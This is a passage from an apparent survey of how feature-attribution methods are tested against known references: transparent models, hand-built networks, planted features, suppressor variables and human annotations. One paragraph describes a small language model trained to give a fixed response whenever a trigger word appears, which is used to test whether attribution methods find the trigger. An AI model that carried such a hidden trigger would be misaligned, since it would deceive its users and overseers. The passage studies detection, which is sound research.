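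LIME and SHAP can fail to recover these scores, even though both produce additive explanations. In an experiment with 40 tabular datasets, the reference for linear and logistic regression was the raw contribution. For classifiers, both methods explained the log odds. For linear regression, the average Spearman correlation between their rankings and the reference passed a threshold of 0.7 on every dataset. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, the correlation was very low on many datasets. On one of these datasets, the best method for logistic regression reached only 0.075.

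The gap between linear and logistic regression is odd. The log odds of a logistic regression are also a linear function, so KernelSHAP should recover both equally well. Part of the gap probably comes from using raw contributions as the reference, whereas SHAP's values are centred. This makes no difference for numerical features standardised to a mean of zero. But a categorical feature becomes a set of columns of 0s and 1s, and when such a column is 0, its raw contribution is zero while SHAP gives it $-w_i\bar{x}_i$. Accuracy on the classification datasets did tend to fall as the number of categorical features rose. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against SHAP than the low correlations suggest.

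### Additive models with curves and interactions

Other researchers have built transparent models that are harder to explain than a linear formula. In *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*, Guidotti (2021) generated synthetic classifiers from formulas that can include sines and cosines. His reference explanation for an input consists of the formula's derivatives at the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

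Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a derivative can have the opposite sign to the contribution. For example, if a model contains the term $x^2$ and $x$ is −2, the term adds 4 to the output, but its derivative is −4.

Their own reference is the contribution of each term in an additive model,

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

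where $D_j$ is the set of features that the function $f_j$ uses. The functions can be curved, and each can combine several features. Most explanation methods give one number per feature, so an algorithm called MatchEffects puts terms and features that overlap into the same group and compares the totals for each group. In a model such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + x_4/x_1$, the last term links both features, so the algorithm compares only one total. A method could divide the credit between $x_1$ and $x_4$ in any way without affecting its distance. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the features in each term match those in the explanation.

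They generated 2,000 models and discarded 16 that produced invalid numbers. SHAP came closest to the reference overall, and distances generally grew with the number of features and interactions. The methods often failed to return an explanation. SHAP explained 91% of the models and LIME only 39%. LIME's distances seemed to shrink as the number of features grew, but only because the larger models it explained were simpler ones.

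Carmichael and Scheirer also trained two kinds of additive model on real data, including HELOC. One adds up smooth curves (a generalised additive model), and the other adds up small neural networks. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 for lists of contributions that point in the same direction and 1 for lists at right angles. SHAP's average distance was 0.003 for the curves and 0.001 for the networks, while LIME's was 0.949 and 0.193. In OpenXAI, LIME had done far better than SHAP on HELOC. The two studies used different models and distance measures, but the choice between coefficients and contributions as the reference is enough to reverse the ranking.

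SHAP's distances are small largely because of how the test is designed. Before the comparison, Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average of each group's contribution to SHAP's centred values. Because Shapley values satisfy efficiency and additivity, exact values computed from the same background data would match every group's total after this adjustment, whatever functions the model contained. SHAP's remaining distance comes from approximation errors, such as sampling error.

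For LIME, the design causes the opposite problem. If a model contains the term $x^2$, the best straight line near $x = 3$ is $6x - 9$. If LIME finds this line, the evaluators multiply the coefficient 6 by the feature's value to get 18, but the true contribution is 9. The remaining −9 is the line's intercept, which doesn't belong to any feature. LIME can therefore match the model closely around an input and still be far from the reference.

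### Networks built by hand

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network shows one known behaviour. They compare this to unit tests in software, which check one function of a program at a time. They pair each network with synthetic data and, where possible, derive a reference explanation by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. XAI-Units also includes tests for images and text, and trained networks for comparison.

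The table shows the mean squared error on five of the tests, averaged over five trials. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline input back through the network layer by layer. Shapley value sampling averages a feature's contribution over random feature orders.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
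| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

All six methods recover the weighted sum, so a linear model can't distinguish between them. The conflict test includes features that cancel the effect of others, and the interaction test has categories that change another feature's weight. In the "meaningful zero" test, a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient × input always gives a feature zero credit when its value is zero, because it multiplies the gradient by that value.

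Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of KernelSHAP and LIME on the harder tests to approximating non-linear models with linear ones. This explanation is doubtful for KernelSHAP, because its regression weights the samples so that, with enough of them, the coefficients equal the Shapley values even for a non-linear model. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values and had a much smaller error on the conflict test (0.055 against 0.470), so KernelSHAP probably used too few samples.

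Another test exposed a fault in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. The network predicts a class, and some of its features raise the scores of all classes equally. These features can't affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get no credit. Most methods had an error of zero, but DeepLIFT's was 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalising step at the wrong layer. When they moved the step to where DeepLIFT's creators recommend it, the error fell to zero. The fault would have been hard to find by comparing methods on a network with unknown workings, because DeepLIFT's unusual output might have been mistaken for a genuine difference between methods.

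### A known formula and a trained network

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses centred contributions as the reference but applies them to an opaque network. In the linear task of this benchmark, only five of the 20 features matter. A linear formula gives each of three classes a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some random noise. A neural network trained on these labels reached a test accuracy of 92.1%. For a predicted class $c$, the reference is

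$$r_j = \frac{|W_{c,j}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|}{\sum_{l}|W_{c,l}(x_l - \bar{x}_l)|},$$

where $W_{c,j}$ is feature $j$'s weight in the score for that class, and the sum covers the five features that matter.

Katakam's own method had the highest average Spearman correlation with this reference, at 0.707. It multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a gradient filtered to keep the patterns most common in the training data. LIME followed with 0.696, SHAP with 0.642 and integrated gradients with 0.559. The lead over LIME is well within the variation between the four repetitions, across which the two methods had standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.041.

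The reference describes the formula that produced the labels, but the network may have learned something else. Katakam excludes inputs that the network classified wrongly, though a correct prediction doesn't prove that the network used the formula.

Another problem is that the labels depend only on the differences between the class scores. If a feature had the same weight in all three scores, it would never change which class won, so the network would not need it to predict the label. Katakam's reference would still give it credit. The correct attribution for such a feature is zero in the test that exposed the DeepLIFT fault, so a method that passed that test could score worse against Katakam's reference for the same behaviour.

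### Do the results carry over to deep networks?

Transparent models are a useful reference because a method that can't explain a simple model is unlikely to explain a complex one. Many deep networks are also exactly linear within small regions of their inputs, so a method that mishandles a linear function may fail in every region. Carmichael and Scheirer claim that their framework can identify poor methods, but not that it can prove a method is faithful for all models. They argue that a method that fails should not reach users, however much users trust its explanations. On this view, a good explanation method must be able to recover a transparent model, and testing for this first can save researchers from running a user study on a method that doesn't work.

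Success on a simple model is weak evidence of success on a deep one. LIME came close to the top in Katakam's linear task, but its correlation fell to 0.358 when the formula behind the data was non-linear and to 0.230 when it consisted mainly of interactions. The reference may explain some of this fall, since Katakam computed it for both tasks by multiplying the derivatives of the true formula by the inputs, which suits gradient methods. On two real datasets, Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages and retrained the network. The scores of all five methods were within 0.010 of each other, and Katakam's own method came last on one dataset. This test measures which features matter across a whole dataset, so it doesn't contradict that method's lead on synthetic data, but the lead brought no visible advantage here.

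Integrated gradients had zero error on six of the seven hand-built networks with a known answer in XAI-Units. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On the version that did this most reliably, integrated gradients came last of five methods, with a score of 0.040 for finding the trigger. Feature ablation, which removes one piece of text at a time, scored a perfect 1.000. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because the straight line it follows from the baseline to the prompt passes through points that don't correspond to any word. A table of continuous numbers has no such gaps, so the tests on tables couldn't have revealed the problem.

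A method that fails on a hand-built network doesn't always fail on trained ones either. On the conflict test, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network but only 0.060 for networks trained on the same task. When one feature cancels another in the hand-built network, the gradient is zero and neither feature gets any credit. Lee and colleagues think that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so some of the gradient remains. The trained networks weren't perfectly accurate, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable, but a hand-built network can clearly be unusually hard to explain. Transformers with built-in circuits are closer in form to the models people use, but their makers also decide how each behaviour works inside the network.

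A failed test should therefore rule a method out only if the method is meant to estimate the same quantity as the reference and the failure isn't specific to the test model. DeepLIFT's error in Captum meets both conditions, because features that can't affect the probabilities should get no credit in any network. SHAP's low score in OpenXAI doesn't meet the first, because SHAP was never meant to return coefficients.

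## Planted features as the reference

A transparent model has to be simple, so an experimenter who wants to test explanations of a deep network can control the data instead. She plants a feature, for example by stamping a watermark on every image of one class, trains the network, and checks whether each explanation method highlights the watermark.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reference for such a test. A data-based reference records the features that determine the label in the data, while a model-based reference records the features that influence the trained model's prediction, which may include spurious ones. Katakam's benchmark used a data-based reference, since it compared explanations of a trained network with the formula that determined the labels.

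An evaluator who uses a data-based reference has to assume that an accurate network relies on the intended features, which DFKI calls the central assumption of these tests. The assumption fails if the network ignores a feature that determines the label, or if it uses a feature that has nothing to do with the label, which even the best possible model sometimes does.

### A feature that only cancels noise

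A shop that weighs fruit in baskets of different weights has to subtract the basket's weight from the reading on the scales to find the weight of the fruit, even though the basket's weight is unrelated to how much fruit is in it. Statisticians call a feature like the basket's weight a suppressor variable.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest case, with two features. The label is a signal $z$. The first feature is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The linear model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. If the signal and the noise are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, their four combinations are equally likely.

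| Case | Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f = x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. Given only $x_1$, it is right 75% of the time, because $x_1 = 0$ does not determine the label. Given both, it is always right.

Both features have an average of zero, so SHAP, occlusion to zero and integrated gradients from zero all give $w_i x_i$. In case 2, this is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so all the credit goes to the feature that is unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that Shapley values may depend on the value function. Conditioning gives (1, 0) in case 1 but (0.5, 0.5) in case 2, so it removes the suppressor's credit only in case 1.

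Wilming and colleagues also study a more general version, in which both features contain normally distributed noise with a correlation of $c$. The best classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which they use for one of their examples, the ratio is −1.01. The suppressor therefore has slightly more weight than the only feature that carries information about the label.

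They derived formulas for the output of many popular methods on this classifier. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction) all give the suppressor some importance when the noise is correlated. The printed formula for integrated gradients seems to be wrong, because it contains squared feature values, whereas the method gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ for a linear model. The conclusion still holds unless the baseline input has the same $x_2$ as the input.

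Some methods give the suppressor exactly zero. The "pattern" proposed by Haufe and colleagues in 2014 replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the four cases above, the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Shapley values can also give zero if they divide the share of the label's variance that one fixed model explains. If the evaluator retrains the model for each subset of features, as the Toulouse group did, the suppressor gets a negative value instead.

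### Should a suppressor get any credit?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label, which rules out suppressors. People who learn that a feature was important tend to assume that it is related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist might look for familiar patterns in a heatmap and ignore the rest, which could reinforce false beliefs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adds that the suppressor's noise does not appear in the model's output, because the model subtracts it out completely.

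One can reply that the noise is absent only because the model reads $x_2$. If the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and always returns 0, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An explanation that gives $x_2$ no credit omits this dependence, so it is unfaithful to the model. This reply follows from a model-based reference.

Perturbation tests also assign importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show this for pixel flipping (a deletion test) and for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs. They count this as a flaw in the tests, but the result is correct if the goal is to learn what the model uses.

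The reply is convincing for an engineer who maintains the model. The argument for zero is better for a biologist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease, since a gene that only corrects for measurement noise would mislead her. One number per feature doesn't give either of them the full answer, because it can't show that the model uses $x_2$ only to correct $x_1$.

The precondition is also limited as a reference because it identifies features that should get no credit but doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the others. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that if a suppressor contains even a little of the signal, its correct importance is unclear.

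### Questions about one object

Benchmark designers usually try to make one part of the input the only possible source of the answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this with computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the reference marks that sphere's pixels. A question about another object in the same scene has a different reference, so a method can't do well just by outlining everything in the picture.

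The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored the heatmaps for the correct answers in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is feature agreement with $k$ set to the number of pixels in the object, so it is the share of the $k$ top-ranked pixels that fall on the object. Mass accuracy doesn't require the heatmap to cover the whole object, since the network may need only part of it.

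The table includes three methods not yet described. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image.

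| Method | Mass on target | Mass on target, large targets only | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
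| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

LRP's lead on the target object is large, but the ranking of the other methods is less stable. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient overtakes integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.

The scores also depend on tuning. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods and ten ways of merging the three colour channels, then reported the variant that scored best on the benchmark itself. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline image in the average colour of the dataset, which is close to the grey of the background. With the usual black baseline, it scored 0.27, well below the plain gradient. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its creators recommend. The table therefore shows how well each method can score when tuned against the reference, which an ordinary user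 doesn't have.

The network might also have used something outside the target. The reference leaves out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape, and a network could infer an object's size by comparing it with its neighbours. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The mass accuracies of the three best methods changed by no more than 0.02, which is good evidence that the network used the target.

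These results conflict with an earlier study that scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the explanations changed. Guided backpropagation failed that test, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that such tests are too far removed from the prediction that needs explaining. In their own test, guided backpropagation put 0.58 of its total on the target and only 0.14 on all the other objects together, so its heatmaps respond to the question and don't simply trace the edges of objects, as has been suspected. The heatmaps could still be insensitive to some of the network's weights, so the two results are not strictly incompatible.

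Harder questions, such as those that compare or relate several objects, have no unique set of relevant pixels. Arras and colleagues made three references for each question, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object considered on the way to the answer. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.15 higher than that of integrated gradients with the narrowest reference and 0.04 higher with the broadest. When the reference included every object in the scene, integrated gradients scored 0.01 higher than LRP.

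### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects onto photographs of places, so that a network could learn to name either the object or the place. Yang assumes that an object should get a high attribution if it always appears with the same kind of place. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network that classifies places could ignore such an object and still be right every time. They found that a network trained on a similar dataset, of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, was highly accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both.

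DFKI lists Yang's benchmark among several synthetic datasets that may allow more than one valid explanation, along with a 2021 study of graph networks by Faber and colleagues. A network can be accurate without using all the planted evidence. Suppose that every graph contains either a planted ring or a planted star, and the label says which. A network can learn to recognise rings and output "star" whenever it finds none. It is always right, but the stars have no effect on its output. A data-based reference would mark the star in every star graph, so a faithful explanation would score worse for leaving it out.

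DFKI reports that a common precaution is to score only the explanations of correct and confident predictions. This removes some noise. In Arras and colleagues' test, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when they kept only the most confident answers. But this precaution wouldn't help with the rings and stars, because that network can be both correct and confident.

Zhou and colleagues take two stronger precautions. First, they weaken the original clues by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. Without using the alteration, no network can have an expected accuracy above

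$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the limit is 50%, so a network that does much better must be using the alteration. On a test set of 200 images, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is below $10^{-43}$.

The other precaution, taken by Zhou and colleagues, is to include in the reference every region that any of the alterations could have changed, because a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, if images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom, a network may look only at the top edge and assign an image to the second class when that edge is empty. This precaution would also fix the graph example if the ring and the star always had their own fixed places.

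One study trained 100 networks to classify images from pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random and one of five alterations: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Because the labels were random, these networks had to rely on the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

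A perfect score may be the wrong target for some of these alterations, though. To tell whether somebody has brightened part of a photograph, a network can compare that part with the rest. The rest is a suppressor, because it is unrelated to the label but helps to cancel natural differences in brightness. Suppressors are an exception to Zhou and colleagues' assumption that relying on features unrelated to the label can only harm performance, although the assumption holds for their example, a white border added at random. A faithful explanation might therefore put some weight outside the altered region when the change is to brightness, hue or blur. A network needs less comparison to detect a watermark with a fixed pattern, so a low score there is clearer evidence of a fault in the explanation.

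*AttributionLab* (2023) reduces this kind of doubt by making the whole test setting synthetic, much as the hand-built networks in XAI-Units do.

### Removing parts of a bird

The evaluator can also build a model-based reference by measuring what the network does when a part of the input is missing. Hesse and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds. Each of its 50 classes is a particular combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The reference importance of part $j$ is

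$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up the part, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same picture with the background in their place. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and this falls to 0.3 without the beak and to 0.85 without the wings, the beak has an importance of 0.6 and the wings 0.05.

A bird without a beak would be an unfamiliar input to an ordinary network, so a fall in the network's output might reflect that unfamiliarity rather than the importance of the beak. FunnyBirds prevents this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. It also draws its own birds, so it can show exactly what is behind a removed part instead of inventing a baseline input.

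This reference doesn't require an accurate network, because even if a network bases its predictions on the wrong part, the effect of removing that part can still be measured. The reference also gives a suppressor credit whenever removing it changes the output, as the reply to Wilming and colleagues requires.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they reduced the birds to white silhouettes on black and dropped three classes that no longer differed from others. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from a central point, which gave series of up to 1,251 steps. They removed a part by deleting it from the image and retracing the outline. Deleting a part can change the length of the outline and shift every later step, so some of the change in the output may come from the shift.

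For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

Tabular data has no empty background to replace a feature with, so the feature's value was lowered by one step and the change in the network's output was recorded.

They scored the explanations by SIM, Kullback–Leibler divergence and, except on tabular data, a version of AUC that compares relevant places with randomly chosen ones. The SIM scores for all nine methods are below. RISE averages the network's output over many random masks, T-SHAP computes Shapley values for segments of a time series, and LORE learns simple rules from examples generated around the input.

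| Method | Binary images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

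No method did well on all the data it was tested on. RISE was best on time series by all three scores, and the plain gradient was best on tabular data by both scores used there. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take this as support for a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, under which no method can be best for every task. But much of the pattern could come from their settings.

### How the settings affect the ranking

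On the table, the reference is almost the same thing as the gradient. With a step of $h = 0.01$,

$$f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x_j - h, \dots) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

SIM ignores overall scale, so $h$ drops out and the plain gradient should score close to 1, as it did. LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were set to compare each feature with zero, so they measured something different.

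This can lower their score substantially, even for a linear function. For $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.125x_3$ at the point (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the one-step reference assigns shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Exact integrated gradients from zero are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, or shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so their SIM is only 0.68 although they contain no error. The score of 0.642 in the table is therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients. If the reference had set each feature to zero, integrated gradients would score 1 for this function and the plain gradient 0.68.

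In practice, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the input one step lower as the baseline, which makes the reference a local slope, although they present the small step as a way to avoid choosing a baseline input.

Another reason KernelSHAP's results are hard to interpret is that it uses 25 samples. On images, it fits a regression with one unknown per segment, so 25 samples can't determine all the unknowns if an image has more than 25 segments.

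On time series, KernelSHAP treated every step as a separate feature. Against a reference spread evenly over the series, an explanation with all its weight on ten of the 1,251 steps could score at most about 0.008. KernelSHAP's reported score of 0.007 suggests that it returned a few isolated points. T-SHAP, which uses the same theory but works with whole segments, scored around 0.4, so the choice of features probably matters more here than the Shapley value.

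The settings may also explain why integrated gradients had an AUC close to chance on silhouettes, while LIME had the highest. LIME hides a segment by setting it to zero. The background is already zero, so hiding it changes nothing and LIME gives it almost no weight. Integrated gradients starting from a black image should give the background no weight either. But if Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions, and about half of the bird's pixels had negative ones, those pixels would rank below the background and the AUC would be close to 0.5. Taking absolute values might have changed the result completely.

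### Why removal favours removal

The formula for $g_j$ is occlusion applied to whole parts. A method that removes the same parts in the same way would be at distance zero by definition, just as the complete method was with retrained Shapley values.

By this standard, exact Shapley values can even rank the parts in the wrong order. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to its score if a bird has both the right beak and the right wings, and 0.4 if it has the right tail.

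| Part | Drop when removed | Share of all drops | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Wings | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Tail | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The removal reference counts the shared 0.6 twice, as occlusion does with the product $x_1 x_2$, so it ranks the tail last. Shapley values divide the 0.6 between the two parts and rank the tail first.

Only methods that make the same kind of change as the reference have this advantage. LIME and RISE also hide things, but on silhouettes they scored lower on SIM than the gradient methods, perhaps because they hid segments or random patches instead of the bird's parts. On the table, where the change was tiny, the gradient resembled the reference most. Redundant parts remain a problem for any reference that removes one part at a time.

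An evaluator can reduce the bias by measuring the network's output with several parts missing at once. A bird with six parts has only 64 combinations of present and missing parts, so she can compute exact Shapley values as well as the drop in output when each part is removed alone. She can then compare each method with the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Training the network on birds with missing parts makes this easier, as long as the training data include all the combinations.

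### Using planted shapes to test the metrics

References of both kinds can also help researchers choose a metric for real images, which have no reference. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) did this mainly for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from *Where's Waldo?* and used the pixels of the shape as the reference. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on pages not seen in training.

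They explained the networks with ten methods and measured each explanation's cosine similarity to the reference. They then checked which metrics that don't use the reference gave similar results. The worst was Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A heatmap of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

ROAD was a better metric. It replaces the most important pixels with values blended from their surroundings, does the same for the least important ones, and compares the effects. Domeniconi and colleagues combined ROAD with measures of a heatmap's stability and compactness to make a new metric, ARCC, which had the highest correlation with the reference on the planted shapes. On FunnyBirds, they used a score that averages three tests, one of which compares each part's attribution with the change in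 the output when the part is removed. There, ARCC was no better than ROAD once they allowed for the variation between networks.

ARCC's lead on the shapes may come from the choice of cosine similarity, which depends on a heatmap's values and so favours metrics that also depend on them. ARCC does, whereas ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a heatmap's values to the power of 1/8, which makes it much more even but keeps the order, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

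A heatmap can also score poorly against the reference when it correctly shows what the network uses. A network can tell a square from a circle by the corners. If it uses only a quarter of the shape's pixels to do so, a heatmap that puts equal weight on exactly those pixels, and none elsewhere, has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the reference. Mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, would give the same heatmap a perfect 1. For the empty shapes, the background that shows through the middle distinguishes an empty circle from a filled one. If the reference marks only the outline, a heatmap that highlights the middle loses points for showing evidence that the network may well have used.

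## Human annotations as the reference

An experimenter can't plant the evidence in existing photographs, medical scans and film reviews the way she can plant a shape in an image. For such data, she usually asks people to mark the parts of each input that justify its label, then measures how far each explanation is from their marks. DFKI counts these comparisons as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness.

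### How people make the reference

The easiest option is to reuse annotations that people made for another purpose. Many image datasets include bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects, or segmentation masks, which follow their outlines. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of X-rays, includes boxes that a radiologist drew around signs of disease in a small subset of the images. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compares Grad-CAM heatmaps with these boxes. A box shows where the disease is, which may differ from what the radiologist looked at to recognise it.

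Other evaluators collect annotations specifically to test explanations. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to circle the area that mattered most for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. Measured against these areas, LIME's explanations of an image classifier had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan take the low precision as a sign that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, but the classifier may have used those regions.

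People can also show what they need to see without being asked to explain anything. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) describes an earlier project by Das and colleagues, who showed people a blurred picture and a question about it. The participants sharpened regions of the picture until they could answer, and those regions formed a map of human attention.

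### Scoring one image

Suppose we divide a photograph of a cat into 100 equal squares, and the annotator's mask covers 20 of them. An explanation method gives each square a score.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring square. If that square lies inside the mask, the method scores a hit. Its hit rate is the share of images with a hit. A random square would hit this cat 20% of the time, or 50% if the cat filled half the picture. Always choosing the centre may do better than a random choice, since photographers tend to put their subject there.

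To measure overlap, the evaluator first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping the squares above a threshold. Suppose she keeps 40 squares, 15 of them inside the 20-square mask. The two regions together cover 20 + 40 − 15 = 45 squares, so the IoU is 15/45, or 0.33. If a stricter threshold keeps 12 squares, 10 of them inside the mask, the IoU rises to 10/22, or 0.45, although the explanation hasn't changed.

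The two scores can differ sharply. If a network recognises cats by their ears alone, and the ears fill four squares, a perfectly faithful heatmap scores a hit but has an IoU of only 0.2.

### ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven English-language datasets in which people had highlighted the text that supports each answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against documents and finding the results of clinical trials. The datasets' average input lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words).

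Annotators often highlight enough text to justify the answer but not all the evidence. If a reviewer praises a film in ten places and an annotator marks only two, a method that finds the other eight would score zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for some or all of the test documents in several datasets. Annotation rules also affect which highlights count as correct. In e-SNLI, the label for a pair of sentences is whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the label was neither, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, so any words a method marks in the first count as errors.

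ERASER scores plausibility and faithfulness separately. For methods that give every word a number, plausibility is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the words that people marked are near the top of the method's ranking. Faithfulness has two scores. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted class and $r$ is the set of words the explanation selects, then

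$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence falls to 40% without the selected words and to 80% with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4) and sufficiency is 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8). High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

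They compared gradients, LIME and attention weights, the weights a network uses to combine its representations of the words. The table leaves out gradients, which had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
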